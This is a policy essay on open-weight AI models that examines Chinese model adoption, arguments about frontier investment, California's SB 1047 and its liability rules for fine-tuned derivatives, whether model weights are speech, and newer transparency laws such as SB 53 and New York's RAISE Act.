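Most of the leading open models are Chinese, including seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new fine-tuned and adapted open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Chilson's point about barriers to entry applies to Chinese models too. Chatham House opposes a British ban on them because it would do the most harm to firms that can't afford the largest American labs' fees.

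A market in which one family of models has a 69% share looks less dispersed than the one Chilson and Whitehair describe. Alibaba has less power than a closed developer with the same share, because it can't withdraw the copies people already hold. It could still keep its next model private, and Lambert notes that the company has usually offered its largest models only through its own cloud service.

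Lambert thinks Chinese companies first published their weights because they needed adoption, attention and feedback. This fits with Chilson's remark in June that those companies couldn't keep up with American models. If both were right, Chinese companies might have less reason to publish weights as they catch up. So far they haven't stopped. In the week of K3's release, President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI, and Alibaba then announced that it would publish the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model. But American start-ups now depend on decisions made in Beijing and Hangzhou, which the 2024 comment doesn't address.

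On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, meaning it had trained K3 on large numbers of Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to K3's performance. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, warned against "bureaucratic controls" driven by fear and by "companies seeking regulatory capture" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). His warning closely resembles Chilson's argument from Stigler.

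The industry letter of 24 July started with 25 signatories and grew to more than 200, with OpenAI and Google joining the day after its release, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. The signatories make much the same economic case as Chilson and Whitehair. They say open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications, and protect customers from dependence on a single provider. They also defend distillation as common and legitimate, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying. They are more candid about the dangers than the 2024 comment, acknowledging that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

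Microsoft's published list of signatories includes Nvidia, AMD and Amazon, which sell chips or computing power and stand to gain if cheap models increase demand for them. Their support is therefore weak evidence that open weights benefit everyone. The list also complicates the use of Stigler, since it shows some of the world's largest technology companies lobbying against restrictions. The Abundance Institute is not on the list. Chilson said in April 2025 that restrictions on open-weight models harm competition, and he made no exception for foreign models. But he said this before the proposals of July 2026, so it shouldn't be read as his verdict on them.

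By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that nobody would admit to leading the opposition to open weights, and that even the administration's China hawks stopped short of demanding a full ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that the government could require every model, Chinese or American, to pass safety tests before it enters the market.

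### Would free models starve the frontier of investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, responded to Kimi K3 with an objection to commoditisation. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress. If customers can get a nearly equal model for much less, the leading developers earn lower profits and have less to spend on the next model. Investors also expect less from these companies and become less willing to fund them. Ball thinks a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

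Kristian Stout replied on the blog Truth on the Market. His reasoning resembles Chilson's, though he speaks only for himself. Stout points out that private companies often supply free goods, and that a free substitute needn't destroy investment. Linux does many of the same things as Windows, yet Android and much of the cloud industry are built on it, and companies there make money from what they sell alongside it. He also thinks Ball's position is inconsistent, because free models are little threat to frontier models if customers still value the frontier enough to pay for it, and customers who switch have decided that the best model isn't worth the extra money.

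This dismissal is too quick, because a better model can be valuable and still fail to repay its developer. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $150 million a month, after running costs, until a free model catches up. It earns $1.8 billion if its lead lasts twelve months, but only $600 million if the lead lasts four, which leaves the developer with a $400 million loss even though customers were glad to pay for the model. Real developers keep many customers after a rival catches up, so the effect is smaller than in this example, but the length of the lead still matters.

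The objection is especially awkward for Chilson because his Justice Department comment criticises antitrust officials for caring too much about short-term prices and too little about innovation. Cheap access to existing models is mainly a price benefit, while Ball is worried about innovation.

Investment shows little sign of falling so far. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, when strong open models were already available for much less. Companies that profit from cheap models are also paying to create them, which is consistent with Stout's argument. Nvidia, for example, has committed $26 billion over five years to open-source AI, according to Tunguz. However, Lambert thinks it is cheaper to catch up with the frontier than to advance it, so money for open models may not replace money lost by the leading companies.

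Lambert agrees with Ball that open weights will slow investment at the frontier, but he welcomes the slowdown. He expects it to be modest, and thinks society would gain from wider use of AI, less concentrated power and more time to solve the problems that new abilities bring. Chilson would have trouble making this argument, since he told Congress that competition was valuable because it produced rapid innovation and helped the United States stay ahead.

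## What he says frontier-model bills would do to open development

In 2024 California's legislature considered the kind of bill Chilson had warned about. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have imposed safety duties on companies training the most expensive AI models, before anyone had used those models. Chilson signed two letters against the bill and sent his own message to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it in September.

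### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. As of June 2024, the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so Wiener was aiming at the next generation of models.

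The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included damage on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, and other harms as serious as these.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol, which it had to publish with sensitive parts removed. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

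Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, as set out in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The attorney general could also sue for damages.

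### The claim that open models would disappear from the frontier

Chilson and nine others, mostly from think tanks and advocacy groups, sent the first letter to Wiener and the legislature. They were responding to an early version of the bill, which let developers avoid most of the duties by certifying before training that their models would have no hazardous capabilities. The signatories took this "limited duty exemption" to mean that developers must guarantee nobody could misuse their models. They thought that was impossible for a general-purpose technology, and objected that developers could face civil and criminal liability for things they didn't control.

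The signatories accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model. But they called it a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier", saying its mix of precaution and liability was incompatible with the way programmers have shared open-source software for decades. They didn't explain how the phasing out would happen. If the law expects every developer to prevent catastrophic misuse, a developer that can't monitor or withdraw its published weights has a much harder job than a closed one, and may have to stop publishing as models become more capable.

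The letter also criticized the cost of compliance, including fees for a new state agency called the Frontier Model Division. The signatories objected to the $100 million threshold because it isn't always clear what a training run costs. They also thought it unfair that a company above the threshold would be regulated forever while a rival could train a similar model six months later for less money and avoid regulation.

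Some of this was overstated even then. Developers needed only "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which the early text defined as less than full or practical certainty, and the exemption was optional. But the California Chamber of Commerce had found a real flaw in the exemption, which required developers to judge what a model could do before it existed. The Assembly committee also found this confusing and removed the exemption in June, leaving every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties.

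### What the amendments fixed

By the end of August, legislators had replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", dropped the Frontier Model Division and removed the criminal penalties for perjury (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). They had also limited the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. These changes addressed the letter's complaints about guarantees, criminal liability and the new agency's fees, but developers would now have to pay for annual audits.

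The bill's defenders also had answers for open-source developers. The committee pointed out that nobody could lower the $100 million threshold without new legislation, so start-ups with small training budgets were safe. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that a person who fine-tuned a covered model with less than $10 million of computing was not a "developer" and had no obligations. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and the committee told the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

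Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University nevertheless warned that programmers would avoid building on models that someone might shut down, according to Kohler. The final text doesn't support that fear for downloaded weights.

Part of the objection to the threshold still applied. Developers could estimate their own costs using average cloud prices, which made the calculation easier, but a later, cheaper model could still fall outside the rules. That helps open development. Models near the 2024 frontier were well below the computing threshold, and as computing gets cheaper, more powerful ones would fall below $100 million. So the letter was wrong about "today's frontier", taken literally. Its prediction is more plausible for the most expensive models of any later year.

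The ban on releasing dangerous models also survived, and the June amendments had made it stricter. The earlier text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee worried that a developer could comply merely by trying not to release such a model, so it replaced "refrain" with a plain prohibition. This part of the bill mattered most for open weights, because developers cannot recall weights they have released.

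### Who answers for a stranger's fine-tuning?

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy to remove its safeguards and improve its hacking ability, then uses it to disable a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

Under the use-based rule that Chilson and Whitehair propose, the stranger, not the company, is held responsible for the attack. If the police never find the stranger, or the stranger has no money, the victims bear the loss.

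Under SB 1047, the stranger would have had no duties as a developer, because $2 million is below the $10 million threshold, though other laws against the attack would still apply. The company might also be liable, but only if the attorney general showed that it had broken one of its own duties, perhaps by failing to test what fine-tuning could do to the model, or by releasing it despite an unreasonable risk. The company would have a good defence if careful tests had found no serious danger. Without those tests, it could face a fine of up to $15 million for a first violation, as well as damages, which could be far larger.

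The bill applied to a "covered model derivative" as well as to the original model, but it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes the stranger's $2 million version. The June text had no such condition, so this looks like a drafting mistake, and the company's lawyers would surely use it. That argument probably wouldn't save the company, which had still released the original model. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm, and required developers to assess the risks of later modifications.

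The company could also argue that its release made no difference. Harm counted as critical only if the developer's release had caused or materially enabled it, and according to the unsigned summary, judges would likely ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the release. This is close to a test of marginal risk. The early version also had such a test, which the coalition letter doesn't mention. That version counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model.

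The example shows that the $10 million threshold protected people who modify open models, but not the company that published the weights. That company remained responsible for what it had released, and responsibility moved to the fine-tuner only if the fine-tuning exceeded both $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed for a covered model. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million.

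The Assembly committee supported the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over such a wide range, writing "It is not clear that this is possible". Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, while OpenAI's guidance indicated that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee left the threshold for regulators to adjust from 2027. Its doubt is better evidence for the coalition's warning than anything in the coalition's letter. The final text didn't require a developer to guarantee safety, but it still required reasonable care over modifications the developer could neither see nor stop.

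Some supporters accepted that effect. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum" and argued that open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm that terms of service can't prevent. In his view, a law that made companies hesitate before publishing a dangerous model would be working as intended. The bill would probably have discouraged some frontier releases, but how many depends on how dangerous those models turned out to be.

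### The "monoculture" argument

Chilson and more than 200 others signed the *Open Letter* asking for a veto. In his accompanying message to Newsom, he argued that the later "reasonable care" standard would make companies guess what a court would consider reasonable, and that the safest guess would be to do "exactly what everyone else is doing". A company that tried a new approach to safety would risk enormous liability if the approach failed. Chilson predicted a "monoculture" that would freeze safety practices and leave AI less safe.

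The text gives this some support, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its safety protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with similarly powerful models. A cautious legal department would have reason to aim for a comparable protocol.

But a court could also give a developer credit for a superior protocol, and would consider the quality of its testing and whether it had followed its own rules. None of these factors was conclusive. Bengio thought the bill had a light touch because developers could choose their own safety measures. Copying can also be good, since a careless company that copies a careful one becomes safer.

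If uncertainty about reasonable care discourages good practice, as Chilson argues, the same problem affects much of the law he and Whitehair recommend. They rely on tort law in their electricity analogy, and courts have long used reasonable care to decide whether doctors, drivers and manufacturers were negligent.

The worry is more convincing when applied to open models. Most companies with comparably powerful models might be closed developers, whose protocols rely on monitoring users and closing accounts. An open developer's protocol could look inferior by comparison even if the developer had put unusual effort into removing dangerous abilities before release, which is the kind of new approach Chilson wanted to protect.

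### His alternative for liability

In their March 2025 *Comment on Request for Information*, Chilson and Smith asked the Trump administration to seek federal limits on such laws. They suggested three kinds of statute. One would limit the liability of general-purpose model developers for damage that third parties cause with their models. Another would create a safe harbour, exempting developers who follow a list of "light-touch practices" from other state and federal requirements. The third would establish a "right to compute", allowing governments to restrict the lawful private use of computers only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

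The liability limit would decide the $2 million example in the company's favour, and it would go further than blocking SB 1047. According to the unsigned summary, ordinary tort law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so a victim might be able to sue the company even without the bill. Chilson and Smith would limit such suits by having agencies and courts focus on deployers and on the most proximate cause of a harm. Their model is New York's deepfake law, which punishes those who make and distribute harmful fakes but not the developers of image generators.

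They think liability falls hardest on small and open-source developers because large technology companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff. A lawsuit that barely affects a company with billions in revenue could bankrupt a small developer, even if the developer wins. They also expect frightened developers to restrict access to their best tools and limit the subjects and opinions their models will discuss. They don't spell out a further difficulty for open developers, who may earn nothing from a download and can't reduce their legal risk by cutting off a dangerous user.

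The argument about size is sound for a general liability rule but weak against SB 1047. A company that spends more than $100 million on computing for one model is not small, and the fines rose with the cost of training. The $100 million threshold doesn't weaken the argument about openness, which doesn't depend on a company's size.

The safe harbour is an odd proposal from someone worried about a monoculture. If following a list protects a company from regulation, most companies will follow the list and few will have a reason to do more. The advantage is that developers would no longer have to guess how a court might rule. Chilson and Smith don't say which practices belong on the list. If it included testing for dangerous abilities before release, the result could somewhat resemble the regime Chilson opposed in California, except that it would reward compliance instead of penalising non-compliance.

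The right to compute would help people who want to run an open model on their own machines, but it wouldn't clearly protect the company that publishes the weights, since publishing a file is different from using a computer. Chilson relies on the First Amendment to protect the publisher.

### Are model weights speech?

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and other software converts it into object code, the instructions a machine follows. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, the 1996 encryption case, the judge compared object code to the roll in a player piano. The roll instructs an instrument rather than a musician, but the music on it is still protected. Chilson and Whitehair base their case for protecting weights on this comparison because they consider weights analogous to object code. They add that recipes and instruction manuals are functional too, and nobody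 doubts that they are speech.

They overstate the decision when they describe it as holding that the First Amendment protects the online publication of encryption source code. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel found that source code is speech, but the ruling they cite only denied the government's motion to dismiss the case. She struck down the licensing rules in a second decision that December, because they restrained publication in advance without adequate safeguards. The case was about source code, so her remark about piano rolls helped explain her reasoning but did not settle the status of object code, let alone model weights.

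Later courts have accepted that code can be speech while allowing governments to restrict what it does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court protected encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said that what the code could do might matter when judges weighed national security. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

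Weights are harder to protect than the code in either case, because a programmer can learn an idea by reading source code but not by reading weights. The piano comparison is also imperfect. A composer chose the notes on the roll, but an automated process sets the weights, and the developer doesn't know in advance what the model will produce. A court could still find that publishing weights helps researchers communicate. But under the reasoning in *Corley*, a state could probably defend a narrow rule against releasing models that help people cause mass casualties.

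One of the examples Chilson and Whitehair quote from *Bernstein* works against them, because it shows that calling something speech doesn't always secure the right to publish it. The judge listed technical information about building a hydrogen bomb as functional speech. In 1979 a federal court temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on that subject, and the government dropped the case only after similar information appeared elsewhere.

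Their argument would be stronger against a law that required government approval before release, because the encryption rules failed for lack of safeguards in their licensing system. SB 1047 did not require a licence. They have a stronger case that courts should apply the strictest test to any rule requiring models to answer in ways the government prefers. A safeguard that makes a model refuse to explain nerve gas might count as such a rule, though preventing mass casualties is about as compelling an interest as a government can have.

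### Do his objections apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

In the veto message, Newsom agreed that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He then convened a group of experts, including Li. Their report mostly recommended policies like those he had vetoed but did not seriously discuss legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

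Newsom signed the resulting law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law's transparency measures as "evidence-generating". Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

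Most of Chilson's objections to SB 1047 apply only weakly to duties like these. A developer that has to publish a safety framework and report incidents can still release its weights. These duties don't make it pay for the damage an incident causes or guarantee that strangers will behave well. New York's revenue threshold also exempts small companies, and might exempt an open developer with a frontier model but few paying customers. Disclosure helps with the knowledge problem, because officials learn more about what companies are testing and what has gone wrong.

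Publishing safety frameworks could still lead to a monoculture, because companies that can read each other's frameworks can copy them more easily. If regulators hold a company to what it has published, its lawyers may also advise it to promise very little. But a company with a new safety method doesn't have to persuade a court that the method was reasonable. The First Amendment argument concerns a right to publish weights. A company that objected to publishing a safety framework would instead need to argue that the state was compelling it to speak, which Chilson and Whitehair don't do in their comment.

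Incident reporting is less useful for open models, since nobody can monitor the downloaded copies, but it doesn't punish the developer for being open.

Of Chilson's complaints, the one about conflicting state laws applies best to open development. The coalition warned in its letter that California would become an outlier, and Chilson and Smith wanted Congress to override restrictive state rules. A developer that publishes weights can't easily keep them out of one state, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. When two disclosure laws set deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours, the difference is a minor problem for a large company, which can always meet the shorter one. It would be a much bigger problem if one state allowed a release and another prohibited it.
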